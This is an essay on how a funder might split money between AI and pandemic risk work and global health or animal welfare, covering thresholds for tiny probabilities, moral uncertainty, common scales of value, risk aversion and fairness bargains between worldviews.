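A donor who ignored any chance below 1 in 10,000 of making a difference would reject every grant and every yearly budget in the table, but would accept spending $40 billion on pandemic research, or on AI work if the AI risk is 10%. With a threshold of one in a million, the donor would still reject each grant but would accept a year's budget in those two cases. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the donor would accept everything in the table. Even a $1 gift to pandemic research would pass, because about 10 cents buys a chance that large.

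A funder that applied a probability threshold to each grant separately could therefore refuse 100 grants that it would accept as a single program. The same rule would reject small gifts for health. If bednets save a life for $4,000, a gift of less than 40 cents has under a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving anyone.

Another forum post, *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, summarizes a working paper in which the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat longtermism. In one of her examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defense systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, though together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody fires. Judging all the efforts together avoids this disaster, but it doesn't tell a funder where to give the next $10 million.

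A more basic difficulty with using a threshold against AI work is that Buffon's and Monton's rules apply to unlikely outcomes, and humanity's survival is not unlikely. If the AI risk is 10% and there are no other dangers, the chance of survival is 90% before the donor gives anything. Spending $1 billion might raise that to 90.004%. Beckstead and Thomas's repaired threshold, set at one in a million, would not exclude this change, because survival is well inside the normal range of outcomes. A ceiling on utility doesn't exclude small changes in probability either. To dismiss the grant as too unlikely to matter, a donor has to care about personally making a difference, which is a separate view from rejecting fanaticism about outcomes.

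Small everyday acts can still lead to something like a mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, another sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger needs no magical powers, because ordinary actions have a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Someone who maximizes expected value has no principled reason to ignore such chances, although there may be equally good reasons to think buying the pint would make the future worse.

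### What the argument loses without fanaticism

Some longtermist claims do depend on fanaticism, including the claim that reducing existential risk must come first however little money can reduce it. Tarsney quotes a 2013 calculation in which Bostrom allows only a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, but still concludes that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives. That is a change of 1 in 10²⁰, far smaller than Monton's threshold. A donor who counted no more than a trillion lives would value that reduction at a hundred-millionth of a life.

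The case also weakens for a donor who thinks the danger will probably never pass. Suppose there is a 1% chance of lasting safety, and otherwise later risk stays at 20% per century. Spending $1 billion on pandemic research then has about a 1 in 20 million chance of securing a long future. If the donor ignores that chance, pandemic research falls from 14 times as good as bednets to about as good. AI work falls from 110 times as good as bednets to 8 times if the AI risk is 10%, and from 1.1 times to 0.08 times on the cautious estimate.

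Other versions of the argument avoid this objection. If the AI risk is 10%, AI work still saves people alive today somewhat more cheaply than bednets do. A donor who gives $1 billion to AI work for that reason is choosing a 1 in 25,000 chance of helping everyone over a near certainty of helping far fewer people. That choice is risky, but it doesn't depend on an astronomical payoff.

Rejecting fanaticism also doesn't guarantee a balanced budget, because a donor who caps the number of lives they count may still set the cap high enough to favor AI almost exclusively. Suppose AI and health work now have equal budgets and follow Karnofsky's returns curve, and averting a catastrophe would secure at least a trillion lives. A donor with a cap of ten billion lives should give AI about 66% of the money, while one with a cap of a trillion should give it over 99.9%.

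## Whether different moral outlooks can be compared on one scale

A donor who can't decide whether to count ten billion lives or a trillion is uncertain about morality, and better information may not help. The most prominent rule for such cases, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, treats moral uncertainty like any other kind. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons to choose it, according to a given theory. The donor multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by their credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and chooses the one with the highest total.

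Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes someone who could lie to avoid a little social awkwardness. They have a one-third credence in Kantian ethics, on which telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100, and a two-thirds credence in classical utilitarianism, on which the truth scores 1 and the lie scores 2. Weighted by credence, the totals are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie. The person should tell the truth, even though they think lying is probably right, because they would lose far more by lying if Kantian ethics is correct than they would gain if utilitarianism is.

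A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object that this rule ignores the stakes and depends on how finely people divide theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If they learned that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gave each 30%, they would have to switch to the rival.

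But adding up scores makes sense only if a point means the same thing on every theory. If Baker's Kantian scores were all 100 times smaller, Kantian ethics would still recommend the same choices, but the totals would be 0.7 for telling the truth and 1 for lying, so the person should lie. A theory's ranking of options doesn't determine which set of numbers to use. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, therefore defend the rule only for cases where it can be applied.

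### Humans, chickens and the choice of unit

Open Philanthropy used animals to illustrate this problem in 2018. In one of its hypothetical cases, $500 could improve 500,000 years of chicken life through campaigns for hens, or one year of human life through a health charity. Suppose a chicken counts 1% as much as a human on the animal-inclusive view and not at all on the human-centric view.

If the unit is a human year, then a human year is worth 1 on both views. A donor with only 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view should then value a chicken year at 0.1% of a human year, so the campaigns do 500 times as much good.

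If the unit is instead a chicken year, a human year is worth 100 units on the animal-inclusive view and a very large number, say a billion, on the human-centric view. A donor with only 10% credence in the human-centric view should then value a human year at about 100 million chicken years, so the health charity does 200 times as much good.

| Donor's credences | Human year as the unit | Chicken year as the unit |
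|---|---|---|
| 10% animal-inclusive, 90% human-centric | Campaigns 500 times better | Health charity 1,800 times better |
| 90% animal-inclusive, 10% human-centric | Campaigns 4,500 times better | Health charity 200 times better |

The choice of unit determines the answer in both rows, and the donor's credences barely affect it. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive because the animal-inclusive view seems to imply that more is at stake in the world as a whole, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

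MacAskill and colleagues suggest that if two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans and differ only over whether animals count, the natural assumption is that a human life has the same value on both. A chicken's life is a poor unit for comparing them, since chickens have no value on one of the theories.

The principle is less helpful for people who hold the human-centric view because they believe in special obligations to other humans. They may value a human life more than a utilitarian does. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man who thinks human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational, and who later decides that the two are equally valuable. He could conclude that humans matter less than he thought or that animals matter more. He would make the same choices either way, but ten times as much would be at stake on the second view. MacAskill and colleagues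 call the second view an amplified version of the first.

### Present lives and future lives

The same choice arises between saving people and allowing more people to exist. In the earlier pandemic example, spending $1 million on research would save 40 present lives in expectation and make 400,000 future lives possible, while giving it to malaria charities would save 200 lives.

That example measured value in present lives, so a 1% credence in total utilitarianism, which counts new happy lives fully, was enough to favor the research. If value is measured in new lives instead, saving someone alive today is worth one new life to a total utilitarian and perhaps a million to someone with a person-affecting view. Even a donor who is 99% sure of total utilitarianism should then prefer the malaria charities, which are 2.5 times as good on this scale.

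MacAskill and colleagues favor the present-life unit here too, and accept that total utilitarianism will then decide most choices that affect the long-term future. They compare this with a factual worry. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation until physicists had studied it, but this was no reason to pretend that destroying the planet would be less bad.

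Average utilitarianism is harder to compare. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the result depends on the population size at which its stakes are set equal to those of total utilitarianism. If they are set equal in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real choice about population, whereas average utilitarianism will if they are set equal in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people. They also discuss the philosopher Brian Hedden's example of a policy that raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halves average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, only someone more than 99.99999999% sure of average utilitarianism should reject the policy.

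In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) study choices like these, which change who will be born. They find that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximizing expected value pushes a donor to act as total utilitarianism and similar views recommend, even if the donor has low credence in them. This supports the longtermist if the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed as the population grows, but it doesn't show what the rate should be.

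### Answering distrust of speculation with speculation

Some near-termists have no settled view about future people but distrust unusual conclusions based on speculation about the distant future, even after discounting for uncertainty. This is partly because such speculation has, or is at least widely thought to have, a very poor record.

This distrust matters little in an expected-value calculation, as Karnofsky's figures from 2018 show. He put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would come to think preventing extinction is at least a trillion times as important as a count of lives saved today would imply. Multiplying 10% by a trillion still makes it at least 100 billion times as important.

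Open Philanthropy objected that this procedure assumes what is in dispute. Near-termists doubt that speculative figures should guide decisions, and maximizers answer them with a calculation dominated by one. Open Philanthropy had the same objection to weighing animals against humans with numbers based largely on ignorance. It called such outlooks practically incommensurable because it knew of no method that would be fair whether or not distrust of these figures was justified.

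This objection is strongest against a maximizer who treats the near-termist's distrust as a probability. If near-termists mean that speculative estimates are usually far too high, they are making a factual claim, and a maximizer can account for it by shrinking the estimates. Karnofsky said that the funder was already studying whether the record of such speculation was as poor as people believed. The calculation begs the question more seriously if near-termists think that nobody should act on these estimates even after they are corrected. But separate budgets then beg the question against the maximizer, who thinks corrected estimates should guide all the money. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt the calculation, but it doesn't show that separate budgets are fairer.

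### The claim that there is no common scale

Coefficient Giving now thinks the most compelling case for its policy comes from moral philosophy. It holds that worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning they have no obvious shared scale, and it rejects the value of saving a life today as a common unit. A person who prizes the social bonds between people living now and a person who adds up welfare across all sentient beings disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much it matters. Coefficient Giving therefore accepts that its budget won't maximize impact by any one standard. It also says its stance is controversial and not obviously correct.

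If different moral outlooks can't be compared on one scale, the maximizing objection rests on a false premise. Moving a dollar from malaria to AI safety could do more good by the long-term standard and less by the near-term one, and no further fact would determine whether the gain is larger than the loss.

Coefficient Giving still makes some comparisons between worldviews, since it denies that any is far ahead and says it might choose differently if one were. Without a common scale, a worldview could be far ahead only by being far more credible, no matter how high its stakes. Coefficient Giving also can't cite the lack of a common scale as evidence that the worldviews are about equally good, because calling them equally good is a comparison too.

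A milder kind of incomparability fits the policy better. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of choosing between careers as a clarinetist and a philosopher. Someone may be unable to rank being an excellent clarinetist against being an excellent philosopher, but still know that it is better to be an outstanding clarinetist than a mediocre philosopher.

Open Philanthropy relied on a similar intuition in 2018. It imagined finding a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary health charity achieves with that money. If chickens count 0.5% as much as humans, spending the same $1 million on hen welfare campaigns would do as much good as improving 5 million years of human life. Open Philanthropy still saw a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment. A donor who shares that intuition has a reason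 to doubt the common scale, but not a reason to fund ordinary health charities, which do far less good than the imagined treatment.

### The part of the dispute that is factual

People can disagree about AI risk without disagreeing about morality. They may differ on factual questions, even if hard ones, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how far spending lowers the risk and how long humanity will last. Two donors who want to save as many people alive today as possible can compare AI safety with bednets in lives saved per dollar. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2018 that benefits to the current generation alone might justify some work on global catastrophic risks.

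A near-termist may count a limited number of future people as well as those alive today. If only people alive today count, pandemic research costs five times as much per life saved as malaria charities do. If the donor counts ten times as many people, pandemic research costs half as much as malaria charities, and if the donor counts 100 times as many, it costs a twentieth as much. Such a donor could therefore move money from health to existential risk without accepting any longtermist premise.

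Coefficient Giving can reply that its health worldview also includes a preference for evidence, feedback and measurable gains, which work on existential risk rarely offers. The dispute is then about method, and the charge of begging the question applies again. Also, only a small part of the case for AI work is factual. On the higher-risk estimate, AI work saves present lives only slightly more cheaply than bednets do. Most of its advantage of a thousandfold or more comes from counting future people, and the funder says it can't weigh their lives against present ones on neutral grounds.

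### Exchange rates implied by a budget

A funder that refuses to compare worldviews still has to choose how to spend its next dollar, and an expected-value maximizer can infer an exchange rate from that choice. At the current bar for health grants, $1 billion buys 10 million years of healthy life. If pandemic research costs $20 billion for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk it removes, $1 billion spent on it has a 5 in a million chance of averting an existential catastrophe. A funder that accepts these estimates and chooses health is acting as if averting the catastrophe were worth at most 2 trillion healthy years.

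People alive today would lose about 320 billion of those years, or 40 each. Under that choice, all future generations therefore count for only about five times that loss.

Before July 2026 the health bar was twice as high, so the same choice implied a limit of 4 trillion years. Lowering the bar, mainly for timing reasons, halved the implied value of the future.

The philosopher Jacob Ross has suggested that facts about the right choice determine how the stakes on different moral theories compare. If someone should follow a theory they give 10% credence over a rival they give 90%, then at least nine times as much must be at stake on the first theory. MacAskill and colleagues think the explanation runs the other way, from the stakes to the right choice. Someone with 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that people have strong duties to the poor should perhaps give much of their money away, but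 that seems right because the stakes are already clearly higher if Singer is correct.

The same criticism limits what a maximizer can infer from a budget. A judge who divides an estate equally between two heirs isn't claiming that money does each of them equal good. Likewise, the funder can say that it divided its budget on other grounds and that the implied rates are a side effect.

That defense is weaker if the rates conflict. Suppose a funder gives up 100 healthy years in one decision to remove a small amount of risk, and in another accepts the same amount of extra risk to gain 50 healthy years. Reversing both decisions would leave the risk unchanged and gain 50 healthy years, which even a funder with no common scale should want.

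### When a small credence takes over

A maximizer might argue that the funder doesn't need to be convinced that a common scale exists. Suppose the funder has 90% credence that the worldviews are incommensurable and 10% credence that they share the present-life unit. If incommensurability provides no reason to favor either cause, the choice seems to depend only on the case where they share the unit, which favors reducing existential risk by a wide margin.

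But incommensurable options aren't tied, and even a small credence in incommensurability can also leave someone without a verdict. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone choosing between saving 100 lives and preventing a stranger's headache, who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence that one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. If this person requires the answer to hold under every possible way of filling in the missing comparisons, they get no verdict, because some of those ways make the headache enormously important. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by limiting how much influence a theory without such comparisons can have.

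Near-termists can also appeal to small credences. On an amplified person-affecting view, saving a present life might matter a billion times as much as a total utilitarian thinks. A credence of 1 in 100,000 in this view would make the malaria charities 2.5 times as good as pandemic research in the example above. MacAskill and colleagues would answer that such extreme versions deserve much less credence than versions that fit ordinary views about the value of a life. Baker replies that a theory and its amplified versions recommend the same choices for the same reasons, so there is little basis beyond raw intuition for ruling out the extreme ones. Unless the donor's credence falls at least as fast as the claimed stakes rise, the donor will end up following the most extreme version.

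Capping the value of outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Baker points out that a capped form of utilitarianism is just another theory, so a donor who gives the uncapped form any credence still has to include its scores. The donor also can't ignore a high-stakes theory such as longtermism by claiming to know it is false, because nobody knows this, according to Baker.

The donor might instead adopt a capped attitude to risk, so that extra choiceworthiness adds less and less, but they may be unsure whether to use the cap. In Baker's example, a cautious option scores 10 if the donor maximizes expected choiceworthiness and 9.97 under the cap. A long shot scores 15 without the cap and 5 with it. If the long shot's payoff were 100 times as large, it would score about 1,000 without the cap and still about 5 with it. A donor who takes these scores at face value should then choose the long shot, even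 with only 1% credence in uncapped maximizing. Baker notes that philosophers have no agreed theory for choosing between decision rules in this way, so nothing practical follows yet. One possible reply is that people should simply use the correct decision rule, even if they don't know which one it is.

### Giving each theory an equal say

If moral theories have no common scale, a donor can still rescale their scores so that each theory has influence in proportion to the donor's credence in it. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as the same size under every theory. MacAskill and colleagues show that this gives too much influence to theories that sort almost everything into two categories.

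In their example, Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer. She is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is to force ten billion people into lives of agony. She gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Under Lockhart's rule, lying is as bad on the second theory as causing all that agony is on the first, so Sophie shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

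MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give each theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The donor subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores, then divides by their standard deviation. Extreme scores then matter less, and multiplying all of a theory's scores by a thousand doesn't increase its influence.

When the choice is between spending everything on health and spending everything on existential risk, either method amounts to following the more credible theory. If the donor can divide the money and both causes follow Karnofsky's returns curve, the split depends on the donor's credence in each theory. Suppose a longtermist cares only about existential risk and a near-termist only about health. A donor with 60% credence in longtermism should then give about 64% of the money to existential risk, while one with 1% credence should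 give it about 0.1%. A budget divided this way looks much more like the funder's actual budget than the maximizer's does.

Rescaling removes real differences in stakes along with arbitrary ones. Baker imagines a donor split evenly between Singer's demanding ethics and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Singer's view surely deserves more influence, because far more is at stake if it is right, but rescaling gives the two views equal weight.

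MacAskill and colleagues recommend their method only for theories that can't be compared. They think total utilitarianism and utilitarianism for present people can be compared, since both give present people the same weight. A funder torn between those two views therefore couldn't use the method to keep longtermism from dominating.

### Trimmed means and medians

Another approach keeps the common scale but replaces the average. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with averaging using a firefighting robot that can enter one of two rooms. The right room contains one person who will certainly die without help, and the left room has a 50% chance of containing four people. On utilitarianism, entering the left room scores −1 and entering the right scores −2. On a theory with a near-absolute duty to rescue anyone in immediate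 danger, the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000. With 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in the other theory, the weighted averages are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so averaging favors the right room, which is the better choice only on the theory with 1% credence.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at a given level of credence if it is always possible to add theories, with combined credence no higher than that level, that dictate how the rule ranks the options. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however low. This kind of fanaticism concerns moral theories rather than the unlikely outcomes discussed earlier.

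A trimmed mean averages the scores for each option after discarding the highest and lowest, up to a chosen share of credence at each end. With a 10% trim, no group of theories with 10% credence or less can always determine the result, but a group with slightly more can. The median, the middle score when scores are weighted by credence, is not fanatical at any level below 50%.

Under both rules, a small change in credence can reverse the result. One example is the choice between pandemic research and malaria charities, with a present life as the unit and a 10% trim. At 9% credence in total utilitarianism, the donor discards that view's huge score for the research, and the malaria charities win by about 5 to 1. At 11%, the donor keeps the score, and the research wins by about 220 to 1. Karnofsky's credence of "easily over 10%" would probably have been enough to keep the long-term view in the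 calculation.

With the median, the switch comes at 50% credence. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that any theory with more than half the credence decides alone, whatever is at stake on the others. A donor who was 51% sure that only present people count would ignore even the certain loss of 100 trillion future lives.

These rules also assume that the theories share a scale, so they don't help a funder that denies there is one. For a funder that accepts one, they limit the influence of unlikely theories but don't lead to separate budgets. In the pandemic example, a donor using either rule would still put nearly all the money into one cause whenever its advantage was large, and a small change in credence could move that money to the other.

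## Whether a capped share is a reasonable hedge

Many people would defend giving AI risk a large but capped share of philanthropic money as a hedge. They might mean that it lowers the chance of achieving nothing, as a mixed portfolio lowers an investor's chance of ruin, or that it gives each plausible moral outlook a fair share of the money. These two reasons support different budgets.

### The risk of achieving nothing

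Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Coefficient Giving rejected the investor's reason for hedging. Dickens went further and argued that aversion to the risk of doing no good makes no sense. An extra $10,000 helps someone who earns $10,000 a year much more than someone who earns $100,000, so people have good reason to be cautious with money. But a unit of good already measures how much something matters, so the next unit can't matter less than the last.

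The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory avoids this objection. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), every unit of good counts equally, but a donor may give extra weight to the worse possible outcomes. To value a gamble, the donor starts with its worst possible result, then weights each possible improvement and adds it. An expected-value maximizer multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much, while a cautious donor multiplies it by something smaller, such as the square of that probability.

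Suppose each of two charities turns $100 into either one or two units of good, with equal chances, and their successes are independent. A donor with $200 can expect three units whether or not they split the money. If the donor squares the probabilities, the values are

one charity: 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5

both charities: 2 + 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 1 = 2.625.

The cautious donor should therefore split the money. But Buchak points out that if one charity protects people against a risk already present in the world, giving it everything may be the most cautious choice. If other donors already give heavily to one charity, a cautious donor who cares about the combined result has a reason to support the other.

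### Caution about the world and caution about one's own record

Buchak also compares a program that almost certainly does a little good, such as distributing malaria nets, with programs that slightly change the chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100 units, a 10% chance of a triumph worth 100, and an 80% chance of an ordinary future worth 0. The three programs below have equal expected value.

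| Program | Gain in expected value | Gain if the donor squares probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1.25 units to the ordinary future | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point | 1 | 1.81 |
| Raises the chance of triumph by one percentage point | 1 | 0.21 |

Caution favors work on AI risk over bed nets if that work is like insurance against disaster, but extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. A donor who gives great weight to the worst outcomes may care most about avoiding a long, miserable future. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that risk-sensitive decision theories don't recommend longtermist projects, and sometimes recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to treat this conclusion as a refutation of the longtermist's values or ethics, but takes no side.

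How much this matters depends on how likely misery is. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and has a 20% chance, while a long future is worth 100 if it flourishes and −100 if it is miserable. If 10% of long futures are miserable, cutting extinction risk by a percentage point is worth 0.8 units in expectation and 1.12 to a cautious donor who squares probabilities. If 45% are miserable, the same cut is still worth 0.1 in expectation, but the cautious donor would count it as a loss of 0.09. Moderate caution therefore reverses the case for reducing extinction risk only if misery is nearly as likely as flourishing, or much worse than flourishing is good. AI safety work might also make miserable futures less likely, which would count in its favor.

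Aversion to unknown probabilities gives nets a clearer advantage. Suppose nobody knows whether a program cuts the chance of disaster by two percentage points or not at all. A donor who puts three-quarters of the weight on the pessimistic estimate values the program at 0.5 units, half as much as the program with a known benefit. This is a reason to prefer nets to AI work, whose effect on the risk is very uncertain, but it isn't by itself a reason to fund both.

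Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) applied several kinds of caution to models of real and hypothetical projects. When the model donor wanted to avoid the worst states of the world, existential risk projects with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years were at least five times as cost-effective as the next-best options. If the effects lasted only 100 to 1,000 years, those projects were about as cost-effective as campaigns against caging hens.

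The results changed when the modeled donor wanted to avoid making no difference or doing harm. Slight caution was enough to make the riskier existential risk projects worse than doing nothing, and moderate caution made even the safer ones worse than doing nothing. A risk-neutral donor choosing between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000 would take the gamble if the chance were above 1%. On one of the models, a donor who demands at least a 3% chance would fund none of the existential risk projects.

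That donor still wouldn't necessarily choose malaria nets, because at almost every level of caution the hen campaigns prevented more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. This result relies on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, so a donor with a human-centric worldview would disregard it. The models are also unfinished, and the existential risk projects in them are stylized, so they are of little use for judging any actual AI grant.

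Wanting to make a difference yourself can conflict with wanting the world to be better. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who cares most about his own impact would hope for the severe landslide.

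Caution about one's own impact can also lead to worse choices. Suppose that ten people will survive a storm if the wind blows north and none if it blows south, with equal chances. If a rescuer moves a boat, one person will survive if the wind blows north and 11 if it blows south. Moving the boat is clearly better, because it gives an even chance of one or 11 survivors instead of none or ten. But it also has an even chance of causing nine deaths, and a rescuer might refuse for that reason. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't come from pure benevolence, though they don't call them immoral.

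James Snowden rejects caution for a different reason in *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019). He argues that people may be risk-averse about their own lives but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others. Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitude to risk, that of the people they help, or some objectively correct one. If most recipients are cautious, a donor who defers to them will be cautious too. But that caution may still favor preventing a catastrophe, as long as the donor cares about how the recipients fare and not about who helped them. The fear of achieving nothing therefore supports a large health budget mainly for a funder that values its record for its own sake.

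### Cotra's three rules

A risk-neutral funder might still want to be fair to worldviews it can't choose between. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described three rules for dividing the money and said she would use a mixture of them.

One option is to give everything to the worldview with the most at stake. A maximizer would follow this rule, and nearly all the money would then go to existential risk, if the stakes under each worldview can be measured on a common scale.

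Another approach is to divide the money by credence, so that a funder with 60% credence in longtermism gives 60% of its money to reducing existential risk. In 2018 Open Philanthropy suggested measuring credence as the probability that one would endorse a worldview after extensive reflection. Dickens considered a similar rule in 2016. Under it, a donor who was 90% sure that all generations matter equally would put $900,000 of every $1 million behind that view and $100,000 behind the view that only the current generation matters. Dickens had doubts about the rule, and thought donors should be so confident in the first view that the second would receive little.

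An equal split is simpler, but its result depends on how the funder counts worldviews. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had two longtermist worldviews, one that included animals and one that didn't, and two near-termist ones. It treated the longtermist pair as one because they recommended almost the same grants. Under an equal split, existential risk would get half the money with four worldviews but a third with three. Weighting by credence avoids this problem, because merging two worldviews doesn't change their combined credence. Somebody still has to choose the credences, though, and Open Philanthropy expected its staff to disagree about them.

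Cotra's third rule is to honor "fairness agreements", the bargains that people with different worldviews would have made before they knew the relevant facts. She imagines giving each worldview a third of the money at the start. If the worst existential risk then turned out to be an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone, it would seem unfair for the longtermist to keep a third. Before learning this, the longtermist would have agreed to give up money in such a safe world in return for more in a dangerous one.

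Such a bargain can benefit both sides even without a common scale for comparing the good they do. Suppose a longtermist and a near-termist each start with half the money and think existential risk is equally likely to be high or low. Longtermist money does ten times as much good if the risk is high as if it is low, while near-termist money does the same good either way. They could agree that the longtermist gets 73% of the money if the risk is high and 9% if it is low. On Karnofsky's curve, where ten times the money does twice the good, the longtermist can then expect about 7% more good than under an even split, and the near-termist about 1% more, each by their own standards.

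The terms depend on what the two believed beforehand. If they had thought a high risk 90% likely, the near-termist would never let the longtermist have more than 54% of the money if the risk turned out to be high, even in return for getting all of it if the risk turned out to be low. The fair division could therefore change while the facts about the risk stayed the same, because it would depend on beliefs that nobody actually held.

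Cotra was reluctant to put much money behind fairness agreements because she didn't know which starting beliefs to use. One option was to ask what people would have expected when organized philanthropy began, perhaps in the 1800s. They might have saved more of the money for global poverty in the 1960s, and spent the money for animals and existential risk around now. She preferred to use what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected around 2010. If they were surprised by how cheaply they could help chickens, they should give more to that work. Robert Wiblin, her interviewer, asked why those people's expectations should have a special role.

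Going back much further could leave longtermists with almost nothing. Cotra suggested that a longtermist at the beginning of the universe would have given up nearly all influence in smaller universes to gain more in the largest possible one. Our universe contains a great many stars but could have contained far more. In 2018, Open Philanthropy had instead thought that fairness agreements would favor longtermism, because few other donors funded the work and AI might make this an unusually important time.

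Cotra suggested dividing perhaps a quarter of the money by fairness rules, with only part of that quarter based on an imagined agreement between worldviews at the beginning of the universe. A funder can also decide now how future discoveries will change each worldview's share, which avoids having to invent past beliefs. She proposed giving longtermists more if AI risk turned out to be larger or easier to reduce than it seemed at the time. This would justify changing the shares as evidence arrives, but it wouldn't determine the initial shares.

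### Agreements behind a veil of ignorance

In his version of the fairness argument, Karnofsky imagined people with different values making an agreement behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of them would have the money. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others will put some money into everyone's favorite causes until returns diminish.

Suppose ten people favor ten different causes, and each has a one in ten chance of controlling the whole budget. If the winner keeps everything, each person can expect a tenth of the good that the full budget would do for their cause. If they agree beforehand to divide the money evenly, every cause gets a tenth of it, which on Karnofsky's curve does half as much good as the whole. The agreement therefore makes the expected good for each person's cause five times as large, although the winner's cause gets only half the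 good that the full budget would have done.

With constant returns, the agreement has no benefit, because a guaranteed tenth of the money is worth the same as a one in ten chance of all of it. So a longtermist who thinks pandemic research could use the whole fortune without becoming less effective has no reason to sign. The agreement is also hypothetical, since no malaria donor has promised to fund AI safety in return. AI's share also depends on who takes part. Cotra said Open Philanthropy excluded people who think charity should start at home, and she was tempted to include those who put economic growth first.

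Open Philanthropy's "outlier opportunities" principle covers a narrower case. Under it, a funder should take an opportunity to do an unusually large amount of good by one plausible worldview's standard if that means giving up only a modest, ordinary amount of good by another's. The cheap treatment for a rare disease described earlier was an example. Cotra regarded this as an especially easy kind of fairness agreement, since a funder can compare an opportunity with others it has seen in the same field.

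The principle sets no fixed share for AI or for health. It mainly protects the first money in each field, which may pay for expert staff and the best grants. It gives little support to the 2026 surge in health giving, because the funder lowered its bar for health grants and so accepted less exceptional ones. Wiblin raised the further difficulty that someone could hold a worldview on which helping a single person is already a fantastic success, and then every small grant would look like an outlier. The funder therefore has to decide which worldviews deserve consideration before it can apply the principle.

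### Parliaments, bargains and property rights

Nick Bostrom and others proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the donor's credence in it. If the delegates simply vote, a small majority can get everything it wants. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tested one kind of voting on simulated trolley problems. Utilitarian and deontological voters could choose to push someone, do nothing, or flip a switch as a compromise. The side with slightly more credence got its favorite option, and the compromise almost never won. Compromises did appear when the voters had trained without knowing their opponent's preferences.

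Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with a model of bargaining by the mathematician John Nash. For two theories with utilities *U*₁ and *U*₂, the donor chooses the option that maximizes

(*U*₁ − *d*₁) × (*U*₂ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what each side gets if the talks fail. An option that gives both sides a gain of 4 beats one that gives them 2 and 6, because 16 is more than 12. Multiplying one side's utilities by a million leaves the best option unchanged. The donor therefore needs no common scale, and a theory can't win by claiming enormous stakes. But like rescaling, the method also ignores real differences in stakes.

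The result of the bargain depends on what happens if talks fail. If a donor has 60% credence in longtermism, failure could lead to a lottery that gives the longtermist side a 60% chance of controlling the whole budget. In that case, on Karnofsky's curve, the bargain gives existential risk about 61% of the money. If nobody spends anything after talks fail, the same formula gives it 50%, whatever the donor's credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that bargaining over one decision at a time can give different results from bargaining over all of them at once.

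In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a Happier Lives Institute paper, Harry Lloyd divides a donor's resources among moral theories in proportion to the donor's credence in each. If a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors the future, the first theory gets 60% of the resources and the second gets 40%. Imaginary owners of these shares can then trade, and if they can't agree, each keeps their original share. Lloyd says this gives each theory more influence over the choices that are most important by its standards, even without a common scale for comparing the theories.

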